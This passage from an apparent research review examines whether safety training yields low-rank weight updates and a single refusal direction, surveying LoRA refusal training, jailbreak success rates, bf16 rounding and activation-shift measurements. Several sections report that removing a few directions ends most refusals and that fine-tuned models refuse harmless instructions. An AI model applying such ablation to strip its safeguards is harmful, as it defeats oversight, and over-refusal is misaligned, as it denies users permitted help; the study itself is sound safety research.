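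Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. In the four models for which they give ranks, the updates averaged 99.2 to 99.8 percent of full rank. They also reported that, across ten models, these stages left between 68.5 and 96 percent of individual weights unchanged.

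An update can leave most weights unchanged and still have full rank, because sparsity and low rank are different properties. For example, a 100-by-100 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99 percent zeros but has full rank, 100. A matrix filled with ones has rank 1, even though adding it would change every weight.

These reports are compatible with Altaf's stable ranks because counting measures depend mostly on the long tail of the spectrum, while stable rank depends mostly on the top. But an update can be far more concentrated than noise without being low-rank in the sense that the argument about refusal needs. One detector joined to one push requires a stable rank near 1 and a negligible tail, and the average updates in these studies have neither.

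A defender of premise 1 could reply that the tail is real but does nothing useful. Biderman and colleagues pointed out that low-rank solutions could exist even though full fine-tuning doesn't usually find them. In their experiments, LoRA needed rank 256 to match full fine-tuning on code instructions, but lower ranks were enough on a general chat dataset.

Altaf tested the reply more directly by deleting the tail from the post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B. Deleting everything below a cutoff based on stable rank removed 59 percent of the update's energy, but accuracy on 300 grade-school math problems fell only from 63.4 to 59.3 percent. The base model already solves 59.5 percent of the full problem set when the prompt includes worked examples, so although the small drop appears to support premise 1, the test can't show how much of what post-training added is in the tail.

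For reinforcement learning, *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the strongest piece of each update accounts for most of the gains in reasoning. However, its test first scales that piece up to the size of the whole update, so a piece with 4 percent of the energy would be tested at five times its strength in the trained model.

### What the spectrum leaves out

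Some researchers have looked for evidence of shallow post-training in the full weight matrix W rather than in ΔW. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025 that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the entropy effective rank of W. Altaf reproduced the measurement and found that post-training changed this rank by 0.13 percent in Qwen3-0.6B. But a random update of the same size changed it by only 0.5 percent.

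Measures of W are insensitive to ΔW because adding ΔW can't change any singular value of W by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. A modest update therefore leaves the large singular values almost unchanged. In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) found this in 12 sequences of post-training stages. The lists of singular values before and after each stage had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, but the updates could have had any rank.

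Altaf's random updates also show how little the spectrum of ΔW determines about the resulting model. The Qwen3-0.6B base model solves 59.5 percent of the math problems. The real post-training update turns it into a working assistant that solves 64.5 percent in its own chat format. When Altaf replaced that update with one that had the same singular values but random directions, accuracy was 5.8 percent. The two updates score identically on all six rank measures, which depend only on the singular values.

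An explanation of refusal that appeals only to rank is therefore incomplete. It also has to explain why training chooses the directions it does.

### How small the updates are

The usual measure of an update's size is ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that the supervised stage changed the weights by 9.8 percent of their size, DPO by 0.4 percent and reinforcement learning by 0.3 percent.

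*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) reports even lower figures for the last two stages, 0.085 and 0.053 percent. In the larger Olmo 3 7B, the supervised stages changed the weights by 15 to 16 percent, while long stretches of pretraining changed them by 37 to 38 percent. Qi and colleagues found the same imbalance across model families. The update from the reinforcement learning that followed supervised training was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the whole update.

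So "small" is accurate for preference training and reinforcement learning but doubtful for supervised training. Even an update of 10 percent can have large effects. The random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B were the same size as its real post-training update, about 13 percent of the size of the weights.

A tiny update can also have large effects. Shiromani measured the leverage of updates, which is how much an update shifts a model's next-token probabilities divided by how much a random update of the same size shifts them. Both shifts are measured in KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions) and estimated for very small steps. Supervised updates had a leverage of about 5, while DPO updates in the larger models had values from 378 to 22,570. Preference training moves the weights very little, but in directions that affect the output unusually strongly.

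This fits the idea that late training shifts a model slightly toward behavior it is already capable of, but the shift need not be low-rank. The sizes are also for whole training stages, and a supervised stage teaches conversation, formatting and much else, so the 9.8 percent change is weak evidence of how much of the update serves refusal.

### The rounding problem

Very small updates are hard to measure because most released models store their weights in bf16, a format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains, for robot-control models, that the nearest other values bf16 can store are |w|/256 to |w|/128 away from a weight w, so rounding erases any change smaller than |w|/512. For example, a step of 0.00001 can't change a weight larger than about 0.004.

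Careful training avoids this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, usually in a format called fp32, so that small steps can add up. Without that copy, Shiromani found that 36 to 99 percent of the weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B never moved, depending on the learning rate. Altaf made the same mistake in a first round of runs, where 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed, and then replaced those runs.

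Saving the finished model in bf16 can distort the measured update, even after careful training. In a rank-one update, every row is a multiple of the same vector. Rounding gives each entry of the update its own small error or resets it to zero, so the rows no longer share that vector and the measured update can have full rank.

In OLMo 2, 39 percent of the entries in the DPO update and 52 percent of those in the reinforcement learning update are exactly zero. Altaf simulated the rounding error and found that only 13 and 3 percent of the directions in these updates, respectively, were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The updates' threshold counts of 91 and 92 percent may therefore consist largely of rounding error. Both updates have very low stable ranks, at about 25 directions out of 2,048, but Altaf declined to draw conclusions about preference training from them.

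The same problem affects Mukherjee and colleagues' results, because all their models were in bf16 and they did not state their tolerance for computing rank. They also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, regardless of the weights' size. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, criticized that fixed tolerance and used one that scales with the weight. They still found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised training.

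However, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Zhu and colleagues concluded that rounding amplifies a real tendency of reinforcement learning to favor certain regions of the weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 percent show no change afterward because storing them in bf16 hides most of the updates.

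Rounding does not fully explain the high counts. Altaf's DPO runs kept precise weights, and nearly every weight changed. The update still had 97 percent of full rank by threshold count, but its stable rank was about one-eighth that of noise.

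## How much of the weight update carries refusal

Safety training changes tone, length and formatting as well as refusal, and some of each update may do nothing useful. The whole update could therefore have high rank while the part that makes the model refuse has low rank. This is a weaker form of premise 1, and measurements of whole updates don't rule it out.

To state it precisely, split the update to each weight matrix into two parts:

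ΔW = R + E

R has a rank of one or a few, and E is everything else. The weaker premise makes two claims:

- Adding only R to the starting weights gives a model that refuses about as well as the fully trained one.
- Adding only E does not.

The claim about E matters because an update can contain the same ability many times. Suppose a model refuses whenever its update pushes activations at least 1 unit toward refusal, and the update has 100 pieces that each push by 0.5 units. Any three pieces are enough to make the model refuse, but so are the remaining 97. Refusal would be spread over the whole update, even though a rank-three part could produce it.

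Three kinds of evidence bear on the weaker premise:

- Sufficiency: researchers cap the rank before training, usually with LoRA, and the model still learns to refuse. This shows that a low-rank solution exists.
- Localization: researchers train without a cap, keep only a few directions of the finished update, and the model still refuses. This shows that the update contains a low-rank solution, perhaps alongside others.
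- Unprompted low rank: researchers train without a cap, and refusal turns out to depend on a few directions and nothing else. This shows that training itself favors low-rank solutions.

Only unprompted low rank supports the explanation directly, because the explanation is about ordinary training, which doesn't limit the rank.

### Training with a cap on rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and restoring them with full fine-tuning tends to make the model reason worse. They tested whether LoRA could restore refusals without harming reasoning in three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

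Their training set, DirectRefusal, contains only harmful requests, each answered with a short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. After each pass through the data, they scored safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 requests that violate usage policies, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They scored reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP).

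In all three models, LoRA made the answers about as safe as full fine-tuning did. It also kept reasoning performance close to its original level, while full fine-tuning reduced it. The pattern was the same on BeaverTails, a safety test with 14 categories of harm. However, LoRA made the 14B model slightly worse at programming.

These runs used rank one, the smallest possible. In the 14B model, rank one gave the best balance of safety and reasoning on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Changing only the up projection, one of the two MLP matrices that read from the residual stream, worked about as well as changing all three MLP matrices. Limiting the changes to 16 middle layers out of 48 made no difference on AIME or GPQA and slightly worsened results on programming. That leaves 16 rank-one updates, or about 300,000 trained parameters in a model with 14 billion.

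Changing only the down projection worked noticeably worse. This doesn't fit the detector-and-push picture, because the down projection is the MLP matrix that writes into the residual stream.

The task was also easy. The harmful requests had little in common with the mathematics and programming problems, so a crude detector could have told them apart. Xue and Mirzasoleiman left out jailbreaks and did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to recount the history of bombs. Every refusal began with the same thought, which may have made the behavior easier to learn.

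Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a harder task in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, training three chat models on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers, using either rank-8 LoRA or full fine-tuning. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on a separate test, WildJailbreak, and the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Measure | Before | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
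|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Successful jailbreaks | 40.1% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MMLU | 70.4 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Successful jailbreaks | 18.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 54.5 | 53.5 | 9.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Successful jailbreaks | 56.7% | 7.2% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 56.8 | 53.4 | 6.3 |

Full fine-tuning stopped nearly every jailbreak, but partly by making the models refuse indiscriminately. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that the models often refused harmless instructions. LoRA stopped most of the jailbreaks without this side effect, even though neither method's training data included harmless requests.

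The two teams disagree about when LoRA works. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried it on a small chat model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where it gave a poor balance between safety and usefulness. They suggested that LoRA works best for preserving abilities as complex as reasoning. But Mou and colleagues also used ordinary chat models, so model size or the choice of training data may be a better explanation.

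Neither study shows that refusal needs a lower rank than other behaviors do. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained no rank-one update on other data. In the original LoRA experiments, a rank-one update was enough to train GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, a skill that is unlikely to be one-dimensional. Mou and colleagues trained LoRA updates on finance and programming data for comparison. They found that the safety update did the least damage to general abilities and overlapped least with the main directions of the original weights. But they fixed the rank of all these updates in advance, so the comparison can't show whether safety needs fewer directions.

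A rank-one update could also succeed if pretraining had already built a refusal direction, since the update would then only need to connect that direction to the model's recognition of harm.

### Keeping a few directions of a finished update

The best evidence for the weaker premise comes from updates trained without a cap on their rank. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained the base models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with DPO on 22,500 to 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

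They then decomposed the update to each matrix, kept only its k strongest directions, and added those to the base model. To measure safety, they gave the resulting model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, and had GPT-4o mini grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The attack success rate is the share of answers graded 5.

Three directions per matrix were enough to bring this rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's rate of about zero, except in the Llama model with the most training data, which needed six.

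These few directions held only a small part of the update. In the Llama models, even the ten strongest directions held on average 39 to 47 percent of the update's size, or roughly 15 to 22 percent of its energy. Reaching about 93 percent took 2,000 of the 4,096 directions. The update was therefore broad, as the weaker premise allows, and most of it was unnecessary for refusing these requests.

This strongly supports the claim about R, but with several limits. The count is per matrix, as in the GPT-3 experiments. The layers of Llama 2 7B contain 224 large matrices, so the reduced update still has 672 pieces.

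The test also used only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything or gave vague or useless answers would have scored perfectly. Some models may have scored well this way, because even the fully trained ones were poor assistants. The two Llama models that Perin and colleagues rated for helpfulness scored 1.4 and 2.1 out of 5.

They did not test E. The rest of the update might also have been enough to cause refusal, as in the example with 100 pieces.

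Another experiment in the same paper gives some evidence that the strongest directions are especially important. Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's refusals. Perin and colleagues found that amplifying the strongest directions beforehand protected refusal better than amplifying the whole update. Amplifying the whole update also made the output incoherent sooner, which they attribute to noise in the weaker directions.

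### Are the strongest directions specific to safety?

*LoX* does not include a control update from fine-tuning on other data. If three directions per matrix could restore almost anything a model learned from fine-tuning, the result would be weak evidence about refusal in particular.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* comes closest to providing this control. It covers five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers found the strongest directions of the update that turned the base model into the released chat model, and of a second update that they produced by training on safe answers only.

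Next, they trained the models further on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They kept only the part of each new update that lay within the strongest safety directions. For comparison, they kept a part of the same size that lay within random directions.

The safety directions made training on harmful answers and training on mathematics more effective than random directions did. The share of the update that lay within them was also about the same for both. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for the harmful answers. The researchers concluded that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model, whatever the change is for.

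The researchers also measured how much the updates overlapped. In the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with the mathematics update than with the harmful one. This is surprising because safety training and harmful training change the same behavior in opposite ways. Using DPO for the safety training gave similar results.

The strongest directions in *LoX* may restore refusal simply because they carry most of the update's effect, including its effects on other behavior. However, the control isn't an exact match. The smallest set of directions tested was 1 percent of the total, or about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide, and the next smallest was 25 percent. A group of three to six directions that served only refusal could go unnoticed in sets that large.

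Choosing directions by their strength may also be the wrong approach. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose them by their role in refusals. They took the difference between a safe and an unsafe version of a chat model and kept the part that lay in the directions most active when the safe version refused. They used this part to repair models that had lost their refusals while learning to classify news articles.

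In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair raised refusals on AdvBench from 4 to 100 percent and lowered classification accuracy only from 86 to 85 percent. An existing method that adds the whole difference raised refusals to only 51 percent and lowered accuracy to 69 percent, so the rest of the difference seems to have been harmful in this model. But both methods worked well in Qwen2.5 7B. Zhou and colleagues chose the number of directions for each layer based on how widely the activity was spread, so their result doesn't show that one direction, or even a handful, is enough.

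An earlier study by Wei and colleagues also separated directions by what they do, but in the finished weights of Llama 2 chat models rather than in an update. They looked for directions that mattered when the model refused harmful requests but not when it followed everyday instructions. Removing fewer than 100 such directions, out of 4,096, ended most refusals while largely preserving accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning. From this, they estimated that 2.5 percent of the ranks are critical for safety.

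The result depended on keeping directions that the model also uses for everyday instructions. When Wei and colleagues instead removed the single most important direction for refusals, whether or not other tasks used it, average accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.38. The most important directions for refusal therefore seem to matter for nearly everything, which agrees with the control experiments.

Wei and colleagues studied finished weights, so they can't say how many of the safety-critical directions came from safety training. They also studied only the Llama 2 chat family, and noted that models with different safety training might give different results.

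### Training without a cap

The clearest sign that weight updates can be low-rank without being forced to be comes from a small model that Jain and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar. Each input combines symbols for an operation with a string to apply it to, and some combinations count as unsafe. They taught the model to decline these with supervised training, DPO and an unlearning method that makes the preferred answer more likely and the unsafe answer less likely. None of the three methods limited the rank of the update.

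Jain and colleagues examined MLP matrices near the end of the network. In these matrices, all three methods produced updates with a few input directions that responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. The updates' output directions lay mostly outside those the original matrices used. To check whether this was true of fine-tuning in general, they trained a comparison model further on ordinary instructions, and its update stayed much closer to the original output directions.

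The safety update was also scaled up and down. Increasing it beyond its trained size made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs. This is good evidence that the update contains the refusal mechanism and has little effect on other behavior.

But an update that acts only on unsafe inputs need not have low rank. It could use a hundred detectors, one for each kind of harm. The comparison model controlled for where the update writes, but not for how many directions it uses.

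The task also favored a simple solution, because the right answer to every unsafe input was the same single token. Jain and colleagues chose this to imitate how little real refusals vary. They found a similar separation between safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, where this problem doesn't arise. However, they compared base models with released chat models, so the weight differences include the effects of all training after pretraining.

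Xue and Mirzasoleiman's full fine-tuning runs, which did not limit the update's rank, are a more direct test. They are evidence against the idea that updates become low-rank without such a limit. The training data contained only refusals, all with the same opening thought, so it should have been at least as likely as any other dataset to produce a rank-one update in a large model. Yet in the 14B model, the stable rank of the update was between about 40 and 100 in most layers.

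Xue and Mirzasoleiman describe these values as high, but they did not compare them with noise. A random square matrix as wide as this model's residual stream would have a stable rank of about 1,280, so the update was concentrated, though still far from one direction per matrix. Updates from ordinary text were also concentrated in Altaf's controls.

Mou and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on refusals with LoRA ranks of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. In every run, the update had as many singular values clearly above zero as the rank allowed, although a higher rank made little difference to safety. If training converged on the lowest-rank solution, the higher-rank runs should have left most of the available directions unused. The count doesn't show how dominant the strongest direction was, so the updates may have been less evenly spread across directions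 than it suggests.

They also found that LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did in most layers. Premise 1 describes the update as both small and low-rank, but here full fine-tuning, which doesn't limit the update's rank, produced the smaller update. Different training settings may partly explain this.

### Can a broad update have a narrow core?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that one direction per matrix was enough, although full fine-tuning used many. They explain how both could be true with a mathematical model that reduces the network to a single weight matrix. The matrix starts at W₀, which performs an old task perfectly, and W_r would perform the refusal task perfectly. The two tasks use perpendicular input directions.

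Training then uses only refusal examples. These contain a little noise in the input directions that belong to the old task. The correct answer doesn't depend on the noise, so training gradually erases the weights that respond to it, which are the weights for the old task. Full fine-tuning therefore ends at W_r, and the update is

ΔW = W_r − W₀

If W_r has rank one, this case satisfies the weaker premise, with R = W_r and E = −W₀. R creates refusal, while E only destroys the old ability and can have a very high rank. A rank-one LoRA update can represent R but not E, so the model learns to refuse and keeps the old ability.

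They also proved a limit on what LoRA can do in this model. If W_r has a stable rank of s, then LoRA with rank r must leave an error of at least

1 − r/s

where 1 is the error of a model that always outputs zero. With r = 1 and s = 40, the error is at least 0.975. So if refusal had needed a change as broad as the 14B model's full update, rank one should have failed almost completely.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to real models. The mathematical model is a single matrix, fully fine-tuned until it converges, while a transformer has many matrices and the real runs stopped after five passes through the data. The mathematical model also assumes that refusal is low-rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman justify this partly by citing the single refusal direction, so using their theory to explain that direction would be circular.

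They did not test whether a real update splits into a narrow part that causes refusal and a broad part that doesn't. Perin and colleagues tested only the narrow part of their update, so there is still no direct evidence for the claim about E.

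## From a low-rank weight change to a single activation direction

Under Premise 2, if the part of an update that causes refusal has low rank, activations change in only a few directions. This is always true of the output of a single matrix, but it can fail in a whole transformer. The reverse inference fails too, because a full-rank update can shift activations in a single direction.

### One matrix

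A rank-one update ΔW = uvᵀ shifts the output for an input x by (v·x)u. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 0), the outputs for the inputs (1, 5), (2, −4) and (−1, 1) shift by (3, 6), (6, 12) and (−3, −6). These shifts differ in size, and the last points the opposite way, but they all lie on the line through u.

To treat many prompts at once, write their activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X. The shifts are the columns of ΔWX, and

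rank(ΔWX) ≤ min(rank ΔW, rank X)

The activation shifts can't have more independent directions than the weight update or the inputs have. The argument from low-rank updates uses only the limit set by the update.

In a transformer, the first limit applies most directly to matrices that write into the residual stream. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices set how much each token position draws from earlier ones, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and adds to the residual stream. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves, for a simplified linear form of attention, that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction regardless of the data.

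### How rank-one updates can produce many directions

The same work proves that rank-one updates to the query or key matrix instead produce a shift whose direction depends on the prompt. These updates change how much attention each earlier token gets, so the shift consists of whatever those tokens contain.

The MLP layers have a similar complication. In models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, an MLP computes

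W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where h is the input, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The factor φ(W_g h) acts as a gate that sets how much of each entry of W_u h gets through. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how small changes to each matrix affect the output. It follows from their formula that if the up projection W_u changes by uvᵀ, the output changes by

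(v·h) W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ u)

The direction of the shift depends on h because the gate does. Suppose the gate is (1, 0) for a request about fraud and (0, 1) for one about malware, u is (1, 1), and W_d leaves its input unchanged. This rank-one update then shifts the activations for the two requests in perpendicular directions.

This may explain why the up projection worked better than the down projection in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-one experiments, a result that didn't fit the detector-and-push picture. Of the three MLP matrices, only the down projection W_d gives a rank-one update a fixed output direction. Their models may therefore have learned to refuse without any layer pushing activations in a single direction.

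Even if each update wrote along a fixed direction, a model with 16 updates could have 16 different directions. Later layers would also respond to the change u that each update makes to the activations. If u is small, each later layer adds roughly J(x)u, where the matrix J(x) describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input around prompt x. Because J(x) differs between prompts, the same initial change can end up pointing in different directions on different prompts.

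The forum post *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* studied sets of 48 rank-two LoRA updates, one per layer, trained to make a model behave in new ways. Averaging activation differences gave a clean, interpretable vector for only about 25 percent of the sets, though some of the others also produced an interpretable behavior. The post is informal and didn't study refusal training, but it shows that a low rank in every layer doesn't guarantee a single direction.

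### How a full-rank update can produce one direction

For the opposite case, let ΔW be diag(3, 2, 1), which multiplies the three entries of its input by 3, 2 and 1. It has full rank, and its stable rank is 14/9, or about 1.6. Suppose all harmful requests produce activations near (1, 1, 1).

| Input | Shift | Cosine similarity to (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) | 1.00 |
| (1.1, 1, 0.9) | (3.3, 2, 0.9) | 0.998 |
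| (0.9, 1.1, 1) | (2.7, 2.2, 1) | 0.996 |
| (1, −1, 0) | (3, −2, 0) | 0.37 |

The update shifts the three similar inputs in almost the same direction, and only the last input, which is unlike the others, shows that it can also shift activations in other directions. In general, if the activation for each harmful prompt is a shared average μ plus an individual part ε, the update shifts it by ΔWμ + ΔWε. Because ΔWμ is the same for every prompt, the shifts look one-dimensional when ΔWμ is much larger than ΔWε, whatever the rank of ΔW.

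Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something similar in a real model. They trained rank-64 LoRA updates on a single down projection in Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as consistently choosing the risky or the safe option. They recorded the vector that the update added at each of 20 token positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly all lay along one line, with absolute cosine similarities close to 1. A single vector that they trained directly did at least as well as the LoRA update on most of the tasks.

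The update could change activations along as many as 64 directions, but its visible effect was along only one. Either training had reduced the update to nearly rank one, which would support the low-rank explanation, or the inputs had so much in common that the update's other directions made little difference.

A change can also be spread over many parts of a model and still have one main effect. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025) found that, in four models, the neurons most associated with toxic text accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of DPO's effect. Most of the reduction in toxicity came from shifts across all the MLP neurons. An edit that imitated these shifts along a single representation of toxicity reduced toxic output more than DPO did.

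### The missing assumption

Low weight rank is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for one-dimensional refusal. To repair the argument, one has to assume something about the combined effect of all the updates. Let Δh(x) be the chat model's activation on prompt x minus the base model's, at the layer where the model settles whether to refuse. The assumption is that

Δh(x) ≈ c(x)u

with the same u for every prompt, and with c(x) large for harmful requests and near zero for harmless ones. Low rank makes this somewhat easier to satisfy, because fewer pushes have to line up, but it doesn't ensure that they do.

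Even with this assumption, u need not be the refusal direction. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing two sets of prompts in one model, whereas Δh compares two models on one prompt. The two are related by an exact identity:

r(chat) = r(base) + average Δh(harmful) − average Δh(harmless)

Here r is each model's difference-in-means vector. If the base model already separates the two kinds of request along some other direction, the chat model's r will be a mixture of that direction and u. So the argument also depends on r(base) being small or pointing along u.

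### Reading and writing

A rank-one update reads from the detector direction v and writes to the push direction u. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly interprets LoRA's matrix A as measuring how strongly the input matches certain concepts, and B as containing the directions in which to push.

Training need not create either direction. If a base model already has a direction a that is active on harmful requests and another, b, that leads to the words "I'm sorry," the update baᵀ only has to join them. Its rank of one then measures the width of the connection and explains nothing about why harm or refusal had a single direction in the first place. (Evidence that base models already represent harm belongs to the question of whether different models converge.)

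An update may not need to detect the condition itself. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a fixed vector to the last token, whether or not the trigger was present, reproduced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, so the rest of the model must have made the behavior depend on the trigger. Preliminary evidence suggested that the vector changed what the last token attended to. Safety training could in principle work the same way, by adding a constant vector that leads to refusal only when the model's existing representation of harm is active.

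Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, built a rank-one update that both reads and writes. They studied chat models whose refusals had weakened after further fine-tuning on medicine, law or finance. Their method, SPECTRA, takes the refusal direction r from the original chat model and changes a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

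W′ = W + αrrᵀΠW

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Π is a projection that keeps only the part of the output lying in the directions most active on harmful prompts. If h = Wx is the old output, the new one is

h′ = h + βr, where β = α(r·Πh)

This is their theorem, and it follows from multiplying out W′x. The permanent weight edit has exactly the same effect as adding an input-dependent multiple of r to the activations. In the earlier notation, u is r and v is αWᵀΠr. The edit therefore amplifies a signal the layer was already writing along r.

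The edit restored much of the lost resistance to attack, though unevenly. The GCG attack appends an optimized string of characters to a harmful request. The edit reduced its success rate from 66 to 1 percent in the finance version of Gemma 2 9B, but only from 62 to 47 percent in the finance version of Llama 2 7B.

How selectively a method responds to its input seems to matter a great deal. Across five models, adding a constant refusal vector raised refusals of harmless instructions by an average of 94 percentage points, while SPECTRA raised them by 0.2. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which also makes rank-one edits and chooses their input and output directions separately, raised them by 20 points. Another method, which adds a vector only when a prompt appears to meet a condition, raised them by 62. All of these methods push toward refusal, so the output direction alone isn't enough to predict how a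 model will behave. The comparison is imperfect because Chhabra and colleagues tuned SPECTRA for each model.

They also investigated why refusal had weakened in the medical version of Llama 2. At the layer they examined, the fine-tuned model wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than the original did. This drop came almost entirely from changes to earlier layers, which altered the layer's inputs, rather than from changes to its own weights. Inspecting the weight update only at the layer where a shift along the refusal direction appears is therefore not enough to find its cause.

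The theorem shows that a rank-one update can control refusal, but SPECTRA starts from a refusal direction that already exists. It doesn't show that safety training produces updates of this form.

### Measuring the shift from base to chat model

The repaired premise is about activations, so researchers can test it by comparing a model's activations on the same prompts before and after training. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this for DPO in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The shifts at the final layer were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities to their average mostly between 0.92 and 0.96. *D-STEER* concludes that DPO pushes activations along a single direction.

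Raina and colleagues' argument is partly mathematical. When DPO compares two possible next tokens, it pushes the final activation along the difference between those tokens' output vectors. But as *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, this doesn't give a common direction across examples if the token pairs vary. Raina and colleagues also measured a common direction, but they did not subtract the shift on harmless prompts, so it could reflect a general change in style unrelated to safety.

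Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, addresses this problem and a second one caused by chat templates. Chat models take input in a chat template, which wraps the user's message in fixed markers, whereas researchers usually give base models plain text. A simple comparison of the two therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the template.

Nakamura compared three base models with their chat versions on 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless factual questions, using activations at the last prompt token. The first four rows of the table give the approximate number of directions needed to capture 95 percent of the shift's energy on harmful requests. The last three rows give the cosine similarity between the shift's strongest direction and the chat model's refusal direction.

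| Measurement | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions: template in chat model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Directions: template in both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Directions: both, average shift removed | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Directions: both, harmless average subtracted | 41 | 43 | 59 |
| Similarity: template in chat model only | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Similarity: template in both models | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
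| Similarity: both, harmless average subtracted | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Using the same template in both models reduced the number of directions by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so at least half of the apparent directions came from differences in formatting. After this correction, a single direction holds at least 80 percent of the shift's energy in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma.

However, that direction is mostly an average shift that harmless prompts share, and it bears little resemblance to the refusal direction. After Nakamura removed the average shift, the rest needed 76 to 80 directions out of a possible 200, one per prompt, so it is not especially concentrated.

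The refusal direction appears only after subtracting the average harmless shift. This subtraction gives the contrast in the identity above, so the result shows that training moved harmful and harmless prompts apart largely along the refusal direction, at least in Llama and Gemma. That fits the repaired premise fairly well, but it can't show whether training created the direction or strengthened one the base model already had. Even after the subtraction, it takes 41 to 59 directions to capture 95 percent of the shift's energy, so Δh(x) ≈ c(x)u is a rough approximation.

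A small number of directions is not specific to safety either. Using the same measure, Nakamura found that unrelated contrasts, such as English versus French, needed roughly 30 to 40 directions in Llama and Gemma. Nakamura also notes that a complicated computation spread across a network will look low-rank if its result enters the residual stream through a few directions.

To find out which directions mattered for refusal, Nakamura removed the strongest ones from the template-matched shift. Removing one direction ended nearly all of Gemma's refusals. Qwen still refused 54 percent of harmful requests with three removed and 6 percent with ten. Llama's refusal rate fell to 80 percent with three removed, rose to 92 percent with five and fell to 10 percent with twenty. Removing random directions had much less effect. Nakamura counted refusals by keyword, so garbled output would also have counted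 as not refusing. This is a particular concern when the removed direction also accounts for most of the shift on harmless prompts.

A small experiment by Nakamura also bears on the idea that a simple rule needs only one direction. In it, a three-layer network learned to give a fixed "safe" answer whenever three of its inputs were all above 1. After ordinary fine-tuning, the shift needed about 22 of the 128 available directions. With the three strongest directions removed, the network still followed the rule 84 percent of the time.

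### What narrow training data does

The diagonal example suggests that how uniform the inputs are can matter more than the rank of the update. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) provides evidence that uniform training data has a similar effect. The study covers 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as believing false facts, giving bad medical advice or playing a word-guessing game.

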